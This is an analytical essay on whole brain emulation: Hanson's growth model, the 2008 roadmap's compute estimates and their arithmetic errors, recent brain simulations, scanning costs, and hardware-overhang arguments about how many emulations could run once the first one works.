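All these versions take the rate of technical progress as given. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) notes that the transition would be quicker if progress sped up along with the economy. Hanson told another correspondent, Doug Bailey, that he had left this out to avoid being accused of having "cooked" the result. Hanson's paper does include one trial in which technology improves with experience. In that trial, each doubling of the total computer capacity ever built cuts the price of capacity by 46%, a figure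 that follows from the values he picked to reproduce today's growth rate. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth keeps accelerating and never settles at a steady rate.

This result should not count for much, since an economy that has doubled about every 15 years through decades of automation is unlikely to be so close to an explosion. But feedback of this kind tends to produce extreme numbers. Sandberg describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, in which machine researchers speed up the fall in computing prices. If yearly spending at first buys as many machine researchers as there are human ones, their number becomes infinite in less than five years, though something outside the model would obviously stop this growth.

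### Workers who are as good as people, and no better

The equation L = H + U assumes that a machine worker is a perfect substitute for a human. Emulations fit this assumption better than most machines, if they have good enough bodies for physical work. But the assumption also limits them to what people can already do. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, read the model as letting owners freely turn capital into skilled labour, and objected that it leaves out minds smarter than any human. If such minds appeared, the number of workers would be a poor guide to what the economy could produce.

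Jenkins doubted whether copies could multiply as fast as employers wanted. He thought people might be distressed to see thousands of copies of themselves, and that copying might provoke unforeseeable social or political reactions. Hanson referred him to the 1994 essay and said the first step was to work out what would happen without intervention, so the model is not evidence against a limit on copying.

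### Delays, worn-out hardware and savings

Hanson assumes that new hardware is ready as soon as someone pays for it and that it never wears out. Neither is true, but the errors are modest. If delivery takes a year, buyers pay a year's interest before the machine does any work, and they have bought it at last year's higher price. Together these raise the rent by a factor of 2.3, which cuts the workforce in the $1,000 example from 29.5 billion to about 13 billion. Since the workforce multiplies by 2.2 every year, a one-year wait delays the population's growth by about a year.

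Wear has a smaller effect. If a fifth of the hardware fails each year, the rent rises from $847 to $1,047 and the workforce falls to about 24 billion, so it reaches any given size roughly three months later. Neither change affects the long-run growth rate in these equations. Using a different model, Erdil and Besiroglu similarly found that delays of a few years in building AI workers reduced growth only slightly.

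Hanson does not calculate how much people would have to save, but his equations imply that an economy growing at 45% a year with a 50% interest rate invests about 70% of its output, up from 25% before machine workers. If people kept saving 25% of their income, the interest rate would have to be about 160%. Hardware costing $1,000 would then rent for nearly $2,000 a year, and the workforce would again be about 13 billion.

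### If hardware stops getting cheaper

The assumption of steadily falling prices matters far more, because it determines the growth rate itself. If prices stopped falling, growth with machine workers would be 0.01 / 0.23, or 4.3% a year, which happens to be the rate Hanson calculates for the economy without them. Machine labour would grow at 4.3% too, so its doubling time would rise from ten months to 16 years.

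In the 2008 article, Hanson gave three reasons for faster growth: people could make machine workers much faster than they can raise children, computing gets cheaper, and wider use of computers speeds up innovation. He thought the first alone could easily double or quadruple growth rates. Its effect is smaller in his own model, where machine workers raise long-run growth only from 2.9% to 4.3% if hardware prices stay constant. Nearly all of the jump to 45% comes from cheaper computing.

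So far, computing prices have mostly fallen as Hanson assumed. Epoch AI found that the computing a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years for graphics chips in general and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. For AI chips between early 2023 and the end of 2025, it put the doubling time at 1.7 years. In Hanson's equation, doubling times of 2.46 to 1.7 years give growth of 37% to 52%.

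More recently, some prices have gone up. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, reported that Nvidia's biggest customers had been notified of an increase of more than 15%, starting in early 2027, because of the cost of memory. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% in October, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices*. A year or two of such increases would only delay the model's results, but they show that demand can exceed what the factories can supply and push the price up. That cannot happen in a model where the price follows a fixed path whatever people buy. A workforce doubling every ten months would strain the factories much more than today's AI companies do.

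Erdil and Besiroglu's model produces very fast growth without any fall in prices. It assumes that doubling both workers and capital doubles output, so nothing like land holds the economy back. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if one AI worker costs $15,000 and people save at least a fifth of output. In Hanson's model, workers have to keep getting cheaper to sustain rapid growth, because the exponents on workers and capital add up to 0.77 rather than one. Nobody has observed an economy in which labour could be manufactured, so the choice between the two models is partly a guess.

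Hanson's P also leaves out electricity. This hardly matters at $1,000 a worker if the hardware is efficient, but it matters a great deal at $10. Hardware that matched the brain's 20 watts would use about $17.50 of electricity a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, about twice the $8.47 rent on $10 hardware. Adding electricity to the cost of a worker cuts the workforce in the example from 2.95 trillion to about 960 billion, and those workers would still use about as much power as the world does now.

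## The 2008 roadmap: how much computing one emulation needs

In Hanson's growth model, the price of the hardware for one worker determines whether an economy employs billions of workers or trillions. Hanson assumed that price rather than calculating it. It depends on how much computing a brain emulation needs, which Sandberg and Bostrom tried to estimate in their 2008 roadmap. Even within the range they considered likely, the highest figure is ten million times the lowest, so any population estimate based on that range is uncertain by the same factor.

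### Counting the parts of a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom choose a level of detail, count the parts a brain has at that level, and multiply by the operations each part needs per second. They distinguish eleven levels, from broad mental functions at level 1 to quantum interactions inside molecules at level 11.

At level 4, spiking neurons, each neuron is a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. Level 5, electrophysiology, splits every neuron into many small compartments and follows the voltages, currents and ion channels in each one. Level 6 adds chemistry, in the form of the concentrations of about a hundred substances in every compartment. The sum for level 6 is

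10^16 compartments × 100 substances = 10^18 quantities

10^18 quantities × 1,000 operations × 10,000 steps per second = 10^25 FLOP/s

The table gives the roadmap's results for the three levels, with forecasts of the year in which $1 million would buy enough processing. One forecast is based on the trend in supercomputers, and a more cautious one is based on the trend in commodity computers.

| Level of detail | Parts | Processing (FLOP/s) | Memory (terabytes) | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, commodity trend |
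|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Chemistry | 10^16 compartments, 100 substances in each | 10^25 | 1,000,000 | 2044 | 2087 |

Sandberg and Bostrom call these order-of-magnitude estimates "quite debatable", and two of the rows contain arithmetic errors. For spiking neurons (level 4), they allow 10 operations per connection and 1,000 steps per second, which makes 10^19 FLOP/s for 10^15 connections, but the table has 10^18. For electrophysiology (level 5), they allow 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, which makes a million per second, or 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, but they multiply by 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 milliseconds. With both errors corrected, level 5 needs 100 times as much processing as level 4, rather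 than the table's 10,000 times. Later writers have mostly repeated the published numbers, as AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* does.

One real simulation in the roadmap gives a rough check on level 5. In 2006, researchers used an IBM supercomputer with a nominal speed of 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s to simulate 22 million neurons of six compartments each, joined by 11 billion synapses (the connections between neurons). Each simulated second took 5,942 seconds to run. That is about 6 million operations per synapse per simulated second, so a brain with 10^15 synapses would need about 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s to run at human speed. This figure includes some wasted capacity, but an emulation would also need enough hardware to cover waste.

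### Which level would be enough?

Nobody knows what level of detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled participants at their 2007 workshop, who included Hanson, Merkle and Freitas, and the consensus was levels 4 to 6. Two people were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, which track the states and positions of protein complexes, although a mature emulation could run mostly at levels 4 and 5.

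John Fiala, the participant who proposed this ranking of levels, thought that capturing what is specific to one person's brain would take at least level 4, and that capturing everything ion channels and chemical signals contribute would probably take level 6 or finer. Others put the minimum for individual properties at level 5. These are the opinions of a small group of enthusiasts and specialists, so they deserve limited weight, but better estimates are hard to get without a working emulation of at least a small animal. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the hardware requirement as radically uncertain because the necessary level of detail is unknown.

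Sandberg and Bostrom also expected early emulations to need more detail than later ones, since researchers would not yet know what they could safely leave out. The cost per copy would then start high and fall as hardware got cheaper and models got simpler, though Hanson's growth model includes only the cheaper hardware.

### From ten million minds to a thousandth of one

Suppose an economy has 10^22 FLOP/s available for emulations. That is roughly ten million Nvidia H100 chips, or a little under two-thirds of the AI computing in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. If a mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s, as Hanson assumed in 1994, this hardware runs ten million minds at human speed. If a mind needs 10^18, it runs ten thousand, and at 10^22 it runs one. At 10^25 it can run one mind at a thousandth of human speed, so that mind would take almost three years to experience one day.

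The roadmap's estimate for level 3, which models only the average activity of groups of neurons, is 10^15 FLOP/s. Most workshop participants thought this level too coarse. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s. This is negligible beside 10^18 FLOP/s, but it could increase the computing needed for a 10^15 FLOP/s mind by half.

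These population estimates leave out memory, which would be a large obstacle on today's AI chips. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so ten million of them hold 8 × 10^17 bytes. A spiking-neuron emulation needs 8,000 terabytes, or 8 × 10^15 bytes. The chips could therefore hold only 100 of these emulations, although they have enough processing power to run ten thousand. Hanson's lower figure of 10^15 bits of memory per mind would still cut his population of ten million to 6,400. Processing runs out before memory only at the finer levels. At level 5, the same chips could hold 80 minds but run only one.

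The 100 minds would run at about a twenty-fifth of human speed, even with enough spare processing to run 100 times faster, because the chips can't read their memory quickly enough. The roadmap's spiking model updates every connection a thousand times a second. To match human speed, each chip would have to read its 80 gigabytes a thousand times a second, or 80 terabytes per second, and an H100 reads about 3 terabytes per second.

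Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a large computer could hold a brain model within the foreseeable future and that processing speed was a more serious difficulty than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has since risen about threefold every two years, but memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links between chips 1.4-fold. They report that processing speed grew about 42,400-fold and memory 540-fold between Japan's Earth Simulator, in 2004, and the current American supercomputer El Capitan.

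A different kind of program would ease the bandwidth problem. An event-driven simulation updates a connection only when a signal arrives, and typical neurons in the human cortex fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second. At one signal per second, the level 4 sum becomes

10^15 connections × 10 operations × 1 signal per second = 10^16 FLOP/s

This is a hundredth of the published figure. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate savings of several orders of magnitude even with five-compartment neurons, because synapses account for most of the computation. They caution that tracking so many separate events adds overhead, and that detailed neuron models, which change continuously, are hard to run this way. The emulation also still has to store every connection, including idle ones, so this kind of program does little to increase the number of minds that fit on a given set of chips.

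### Matching a brain is cheaper than copying one

People often take the computing needed for one digital worker from a different kind of estimate, which is how much computing it takes to match the brain's performance. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough. After consulting more than 30 experts, he found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible and put the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%.

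One of his methods shows how matching what a brain does differs from emulating it. He takes a part of the brain whose work an artificial system can already approximate, such as the retina or part of the visual cortex, and scales up that system's computing to the size of the whole brain. An image-recognition program can do some of the visual cortex's job without anything corresponding to its individual neurons. The builders of an emulation cannot make that substitution without first understanding what the neurons do. Emulation is attractive because it requires so little understanding of the mind, but without that understanding its builders have to simulate a great deal that may not matter.

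Carlsmith's main estimates come from modelling the brain's mechanisms, and his best-guess median of about 10^15 is for one type of brain model. But the model only needs enough detail to do the brain's tasks, not to reproduce a particular lawyer's memory of her clients, her habits and her attitude to being copied. Hanson's economics depends on emulations keeping those traits.

Using 10^15 FLOP/s per emulation would therefore overstate the headcount by a factor of 1,000 if each one needs 10^18, and by a factor of 10 million if each needs 10^22. Event-driven programs could close much of the processing gap at level 4, but not the memory gap. Carlsmith's figure matches Hanson's by coincidence and is not evidence for it.

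AI Impacts lists estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, but many of them also measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The lowest come from scaling up estimates for the retina. The highest assumes that microtubules, tiny structural tubes inside cells, compute by switching state every nanosecond. K. Eric Drexler compared AI systems with the brain at narrow tasks and put the brain's basic functional capacity below 10^15 FLOP/s.

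### Did $1 million buy a brain in 2019?

The forecast that $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s did not come true. Carlsmith puts the price of an Nvidia V100, a leading AI chip of the time, at about $10,000 for 10^14 FLOP/s. A million dollars would have bought a hundred of them, or 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 1% of the forecast. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer cost about $1 billion for 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that price, $1 million bought 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 1/2,500 of the forecast.

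Most of the error appears to be a mistake in the roadmap's table. An appendix gives the supercomputer trend as a formula:

millions of FLOP/s per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((year − 2008)/3.7)

The formula starts from Roadrunner, a 2008 machine that reached about 10^15 FLOP/s for about $100 million. For a budget of $1 million, it gives roughly 10^16 FLOP/s in 2019, which matches what the V100s would have delivered, and 10^18 in mid-2026. The published years fit a $100 million machine. For $1 million, they should have been 2026, 2041 and 2052. The commodity forecasts do not have this problem.

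By 2026 computers this fast were no longer remarkable. Germany's JUPITER, one of the machines used in *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026), reaches 10^18 FLOP/s and ranked only fifth in the world in June. Their price depends on the kind of arithmetic. El Capitan runs at 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such machines at $600 million, so 10^18 FLOP/s costs about $345 million. The commodity trend, extended to 2026, gives about $440 million, so on this measure the cautious forecast was the more accurate one.

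AI chips are far cheaper for their rated speed, but a brain model may not reach that speed. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of $15,000 for 10^15 FLOP/s in 2023 puts 10^18 at $15 million, and perhaps $5 million by late 2026 if prices have kept halving every two years or so. The chips reach their rated speed by multiplying large, dense blocks of low-precision numbers, whereas a brain model is sparse and irregular, since each neuron connects to only a few thousand of the 86 billion others. On ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an H100 runs at about 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a fifteenth of its rating for AI. If a brain model could use only that, the price would be 15 times higher, or $75 million to $225 million. Enough processing for one spiking-neuron emulation in 2026 is therefore likely to cost around $100 million or a few times that, unless event-driven methods reduce the requirement.

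In Hanson's model, investors would not build machine workers at or near this price. In the earlier example of a $100 trillion economy, the first ones paid for themselves at a price between $8,400 and $16,000.

### The largest simulations so far

Several groups have simulated networks with about as many neurons as a human brain. In 2021 a Japanese team ran a model of the cerebellum with 68 billion neurons on 82,944 nodes of the K supercomputer, taking 578 seconds to simulate one second of brain time. Researchers at Fudan University in China then simulated a whole brain of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs, the type of chip that also runs most AI. According to *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), one second of brain time took 65 seconds when neurons fired seven times a second on average, and up to 119 seconds at higher firing rates.

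The Fudan model is human-sized, but the team inferred its connections from brain scans that divide the brain into blocks 3 millimetres across, rather than copying an individual's wiring. They tuned the model until its overall activity resembled a real scan. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, it averages about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the number in a real brain. The GPUs had about 224 terabytes of memory in total, less than 3% of the roadmap's estimate for a spiking-neuron emulation.

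Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated the same number of neurons with about twice as many synapses, 100 trillion, on 18,432 nodes of China's LineShine supercomputer. Their program sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, roughly 1% of the nodes' combined peak speed of about 2.2 × 10^18. Brain models spend much of their time moving data. The processors in this simulation exchange messages averaging 357 bytes, but network links typically need packets of several thousand bytes to work at full speed. Estimating the number of digital workers by dividing the rated speed of the world's chips by the FLOP/s of one emulation assumes that the chips run at their rated speed, which no brain simulation has come close to achieving.

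Feng and colleagues save memory by recalculating synapses when needed, using a repeatable random process, instead of storing them. Eugene Izhikevich did something similar in 2005 with 10^15 synapses on 27 processors, and each simulated second took 50 days. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that approach "rather ill suited for brain emulation". It works when any plausible set of connections will do, but a particular person's memories and skills presumably depend on their actual connections, which an emulation would have to store.

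Schons, who led the State of Brain Emulation project, estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest kind of neuron would need about 10^19 FLOP/s, one to three million gigabytes of memory and around 20,000 GPUs. The processing figure matches the roadmap's level 4 estimate once the roadmap's multiplication is corrected. For a mouse, he estimates about 20 GPUs and 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 50 to 100 times the 10^14 FLOP/s in the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Their figure is about what the neurons alone would need, so it probably leaves out the synapses.

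If those GPUs are about as good as H100s, all the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 could run 800 human emulations. If each emulation needed 10^15 FLOP/s, the same chips would seem to support 16 million.

Zanichelli and colleagues also work out a more detailed case, with five compartments per neuron. They think a human brain at that level would need a cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s. But both cases leave out the long-term changes in synapses through which people learn, so an emulated lawyer built this way could not form lasting memories.

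### What it costs to scan a person

The wiring data are much further away than the computers. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that mapping one mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to correct the traced neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks $100 million and five years might be enough, thanks to better microscopy, chemical labels that give each neuron its own colour, and a Google program that cuts the correction work about 80-fold.

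A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Schons scales up from the mouse at current equipment costs and estimates that the first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion, and each one after that tens of billions. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the whole process would have to cost about one cent per neuron, compared with about $100 per neuron in recent projects on small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that mapping a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working at their current speed.

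Schons's optimistic guess is that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, but he allows for costs ten times higher and a delay of 20 to 50 years. He expects it to be a generic human brain assembled from many people's data, without any one person's memories or personality. It would have no profession to copy, so somebody would have to train it.

Hanson's argument about wages is weaker if scans stay this expensive. A $20 billion scan adds $20,000 to the cost of each copy if a firm makes a million copies, but $25 million if it has hardware for only 800. Expensive scans would also reduce competition. Hanson expected pay to fall close to hardware cost once emulations from about a thousand scanned people were competing for jobs, and scanning that many people would cost $20 trillion. With only a handful of clans, each could limit its numbers to keep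 its pay up.

### Competing with trained models

Even a perfect emulation would be expensive to run on present hardware. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour, or $80 million for a working year of 2,000 hours. That is 800 times the pay of Hanson's $100,000 contract lawyer. If computing keeps halving in price every two years, the emulation would cost the same as the lawyer in about 19 years, in the mid-2040s, roughly when Schons thinks the first human emulation might exist.

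By then, however, the emulation's main competitor would probably be a trained model running on the same chips. If a model needed 16 GPUs to do the lawyer's work, one emulation's hardware could run 1,250 copies of it, and cheaper chips would not change that ratio. The gap is likely to stay large because the brain evolved to work with cells and chemistry and to control a body. A faithful copy has to reproduce all of that on hardware it does not suit, while a model built for legal work can leave most of it out.

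The gap could shrink if researchers trained a smaller network to imitate an emulation. The network might imitate someone's next few sentences well, but it is much less clear that it would still think and learn like the original after a year of work. Because it would be a trained model rather than an emulation, the roadmap's estimates of computing per copy would no longer apply.

Emulations could still find work where a client wants one particular person's judgement, but that would support a small population. They could also find work if AI progress stopped short of human ability for decades, though events in 2026 make that look unlikely. Hanson's 1994 argument requires emulation to arrive while human labour is still valuable, and on Schons's dates it would probably come too late.

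## How many copies could run when the first emulation works

The number of emulations that could run when the first one works depends on how much computing each one needs and on which of three technologies is ready last: a large enough computer, a scan of a brain, or neuron models good enough to turn the scan into a working mind. If the computer comes last, the first emulation will take up nearly all the hardware its builders can afford. If the scan or the neuron models come last, computers will have kept getting cheaper, and the builders may be able to start many copies at once. The hardware surplus, which most writers call a "hardware overhang", is the computing power that exists beyond what one copy needs when the first working copy appears.

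### Late means sudden

Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Anders Sandberg presented the argument at a philosophy conference in 2010. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), begins with a forecast by several AI researchers. They expected computers more powerful than a brain to become cheap within a few decades and software with human abilities to follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would exist before 2060. Critics usually attacked the software prediction, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program human abilities into it.

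Shulman and Sandberg argued that critics who think hardware is the obstacle should expect the first human-level AI to need one of the largest computers anyone can afford. That would leave little computing power for a second copy, and the number of copies would grow only as hardware did. Those who think software is the obstacle should expect hardware to have passed the requirement long before, leaving room for many copies or very fast ones. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a blog summary, concludes that it is hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth. It adds that the same applies to emulations if neuroscience is what delays them.

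Suppose a project sets aside enough money for the hardware to run one emulation at human speed, but the neuron models take another 20 years. If prices halve every two years, they halve ten times during the wait:

copies = 2^(wait / halving time) = 2^(20/2) = 1,024

Now the money planned for one copy pays for about 1,000. With the longest and shortest halving times that Epoch AI measured, 2.46 and 1.7 years, it would pay for about 280 or 3,500. The machine workforce in Hanson's growth model, which grows by 80% a year, compounded continuously, would take almost nine years to multiply by 1,000.

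The world could run more copies than the project can, because other people own computers too. If the project's machine has 1% of the world's suitable computing power, the world could run 100 copies even if adequate hardware is the last requirement to be met. If the hardware is ready 20 years before the first emulation works, the world could run about 100,000, assuming the total value of its computers stays the same.

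The surplus also depends on when the wait began. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), updated in 2020, gave a 30% chance that hardware matching the brain's computing at the brain's running cost already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would arrive later. An early date and a late one could easily be 20 years apart, which changes the surplus by a factor of 1,000.

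### Does better hardware produce better AI?

Shulman and Sandberg found the link between hardware and AI performance fairly weak in many fields. Faster computers had clearly helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often produced bigger jumps. Sandberg wrote that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without a comparable improvement in machine intelligence. He suspected that progress in AI depended on rare ideas that had to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for a year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten.

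Chess is an example where this has been measured. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the modern program Stockfish running on a 1994 home computer plays as well as Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Home computers were therefore good enough for world-class chess three years before a supercomputer managed it. But IBM made up for weaker software with a much bigger machine, so the first system to beat the champion had no surplus hardware. The surplus appeared later as the software improved.

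Developers can make this kind of trade whenever software improves gradually, and it usually does. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and that they mostly came in small steps. This makes a large surplus less likely for AI, because someone will probably build the first system as soon as an expensive computer and mediocre software are jointly good enough. Salamon (2011), also of the Singularity Institute, wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck. That view has aged badly, since much of the progress since then has come from training larger models on far more hardware. (Training leaves a surplus of its own when it ends and the hardware becomes free to run copies, as If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*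 points out.)

The argument applies better to emulation. A bigger computer can make up for some missing neuroscience by running a finer model of each cell, but emulation still requires a brain scan.

### Hanson on political delay

Hanson made a similar argument in 1994 about delays caused by politics. Engineers can keep improving computers while a government bans emulation, so the longer the ban lasts, he argued, the cheaper it becomes to copy an emulation or run it fast once someone makes one. The change would then be more sudden, with a greater risk of military and social instability.

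A later transition would also be more unequal. Say a 20-year ban ends with computing 1,000 times cheaper. The budget that would once have run one emulation at human speed could then run the first person scanned at 1,000 times that speed, if the work can be divided among 1,000 times as many processors. She would gain about 80 years of experience in a month, and anyone scanned after that would have to compete with copies of her. Hanson concluded that people who want a more equal transition should, if anything, try to speed up emulation research.

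This assumes that only hardware improves during the delay. If scanning also became much cheaper, thousands of people could be ready on the first day, and no small group would have such a lead. Hanson made an exception for nanotechnology, where he thought a delay would make the change less sudden because ordinary manufacturing would have more time to catch up. The same may now be true of emulation, since trained models could take over much of the work during a delay and leave emulations less to change. Sandberg considered the opposite remedy, slowing the improvement of computers to shrink the surplus, but he doubted that anyone would want to do it.

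### Sandberg's 2014 model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate when emulation would arrive and which technology would hold it up. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the outcome, and repeats this many times to see how often each outcome occurs. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios with these inputs:

- The level of detail varies around detailed electrophysiology, usually by about one level.
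- The hardware budget is between $1 million and $1 billion, with $1–10 million as likely as $100 million–$1 billion.
- Computing per dollar follows an S-shaped curve fitted to past data, so it eventually levels off.
- Serious work on scanning starts at some point within 30 years and typically succeeds about ten years later.
- The neuroscience starts at the same time, but its duration is much more uncertain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

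Emulation arrives in each scenario once the last requirement is met. Sandberg then repeated the exercise with an older hardware dataset, and again with steady exponential growth instead of the S-curve.

| Hardware projection | Median arrival | Middle half of arrival dates | Hardware comes last | Hardware never good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, main data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 56% | 20% |
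| S-curve, older data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 32% | 51% |
| Steady exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Usually | Never happens |

In the main version, neuroscience comes last in 35% of scenarios and scanning in 8%, so there is some surplus in about 43%. With the older data the figure is about two-thirds, and with exponential growth a surplus is uncommon. Sandberg wrote that the alternatives do not change his conclusions drastically, but they matter a great deal for the first-day population. The versions differ only in which record of past computer prices he used and how he extended it.

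He measured the surplus as the number of emulations that $1 million of hardware could run when the first emulation works. When hardware is the last requirement to be met, the surplus is between 0.001 and 1, because the project can only just afford a single copy. In the most typical half of scenarios it is below 1,000, but the upper quarter reaches several billion copies and the upper tenth reaches 10^16.

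The largest numbers are not credible. If prices halve every two years, a surplus of 10^16 takes more than a century to build up. Sandberg's scenarios reach that surplus sooner when the brain is unexpectedly simple and hardware improves extremely fast. At the top of his 90% range for 2100, a dollar buys 3 × 10^52 instructions per second. He also cites a physical limit of about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter, so a dollar would have to buy at least 300 kilograms of computer running at that limit. Sandberg questioned how much weight these scenarios deserved and described the inputs as his own guesses.

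His distinction between the obstacles is useful even without the probabilities. If hardware is the last obstacle, emulations of smaller animals will work for years beforehand and give people plenty of warning. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough could follow decades of little apparent progress. If scanning comes last, there may be many copies of very few people.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong post whose author made many of the estimates with an AI model's help, estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, with memory as the limiting factor. At 20,000 chips each, all the world's AI hardware could run about 2,000 emulations at the end of 2026. Hardware no longer looks like the final obstacle, because scanning and knowledge of how synapses change over hours and days lag far behind.

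Suppose the first human emulation works in 2046, close to Schons's optimistic guess. If the world's AI hardware keeps its present value while prices halve every two years, it could run about two million copies. The true figure could be lower, because memory has improved more slowly than processing speed, or higher, because companies are still adding hardware quickly. But the estimate would have to be several hundred times too low for the true figure to reach a billion.

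### Computers that other people are using

A hardware surplus leads to a large population only if owners let emulations use their computers. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* includes this condition in its definition. With 1% of the world's AI hardware, a share the LessWrong post describes as generous, 20,000 copies could run instead of two million.

Chip owners will want to earn at least as much from running emulations as they already do from other work. Starting from 2026 rents, prices would have to keep halving for about 19 years before an emulation cost no more than Hanson's $100,000 contract lawyer. A thousandfold surplus, measured from when a large project could first afford the hardware, would therefore make an emulated lawyer only slightly cheaper than a human one. Sandberg thought emulations would be roughly competitive with people at $1 million each. Hanson's growth model requires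 a lower price, since the first machine workers pay for themselves only when $1 million buys 60 to 120 of them.

Shulman argued in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) that a government could bypass the market by handing over much of the capacity of its server farms, enough for "many millions of copies" at human speed once an emulation cost less than a highly paid worker. A private project could sell music, games and books made by fast emulations, or ask a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for computer time. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson expected ordinary sales to start more slowly, since regulators, customers and employers might take months or years to accept emulations as workers.

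The economist James Miller pointed out in *Billion Dollar Bots* (2008) that a project could also rent hardware. He estimated that $300 million could pay for 1,000 off-peak hours on $3 billion worth of it. He also expected the first emulation to run slowly, perhaps at a tenth of human speed. Renting and running slowly each cut the money needed for a demonstration tenfold, so if hardware is the obstacle, together they bring the first emulation forward by about 13 years. It would then arrive long before copies were cheap, giving people years to prepare.

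### Wasteful first copies

The first emulation will probably be more detailed than it needs to be, as the roadmap predicted. Hanson expected its builders to cut its computing needs by several orders of magnitude fairly easily, after which further reductions would be hard. If the first version needs 1,000 times as much computing as a later one, hardware that could run 1,000 copies of the later version would run only one copy of the first. The population could then grow from one to 1,000 on the same hardware as engineers simplified the model.

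Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make such savings without understanding how the emulation worked, and thought that people who could make them could also make the emulation smarter. Hanson replied that he was comparing later versions with an overly detailed first one. The roadmap's figures support him, since leaving out chemistry alone cuts the computing needed by a factor of 1,000 or more. People could keep that simplification if the emulation still behaved normally, even without knowing why it did.

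Shulman thought emulated researchers would do the trimming themselves. He described the process with three quantities: s, the researcher-years already spent on improving emulations; h, the project's hardware; and e, the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run, which rises with s. In symbols,

ds/dt = h × e(s)

With 1,000 times the hardware, research initially goes 1,000 times faster, and each improvement makes room for more researchers. But if neuroscience came last because its ideas and experiments have to follow one another, adding researchers should help much less. This belief about neuroscience leads people to expect a large surplus, but it is also a reason to doubt that the copies would improve themselves explosively. Trimming may be an exception, because its experiments run on computers. Engineers could run a trimmed emulation at 1,000 times human speed and check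 in about nine hours whether it stays sane for a subjective year.

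## The Age of Em: where the billions and trillions come from

A hardware surplus might let thousands or perhaps millions of emulations start work soon after the first one. *The Age of Em* describes a later time, when factories mass-produce hardware for emulations. In the *Introduction* and opening chapters, Hanson puts "many billions (and perhaps trillions)" of emulations in a few tall, dense cities. This is the clearest total in the book, but he gives no calculation for it there.

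### Clans and Georges

Most of Hanson's other large numbers are counts of the copies of a single mind, not of the whole em population. In his 2012 talk, he supposed that employers would pick a few hundred of the seven billion people alive, perhaps 300, and make trillions of copies of them. With so few originals, everyone would know everyone else's type. He gave the example of meeting "one of seven trillion Georges", where seven trillion is the size of a single clan. The trillions in his 2008 article were also copies of each mind.

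The clans in the book are much smaller. Their members get advice based on the lives of millions of similar copies, and the thousand most productive clans earn most of the wages. In slides for a later talk, Hanson also described billions of emulations in a few city-states, with millions or more in each clan.

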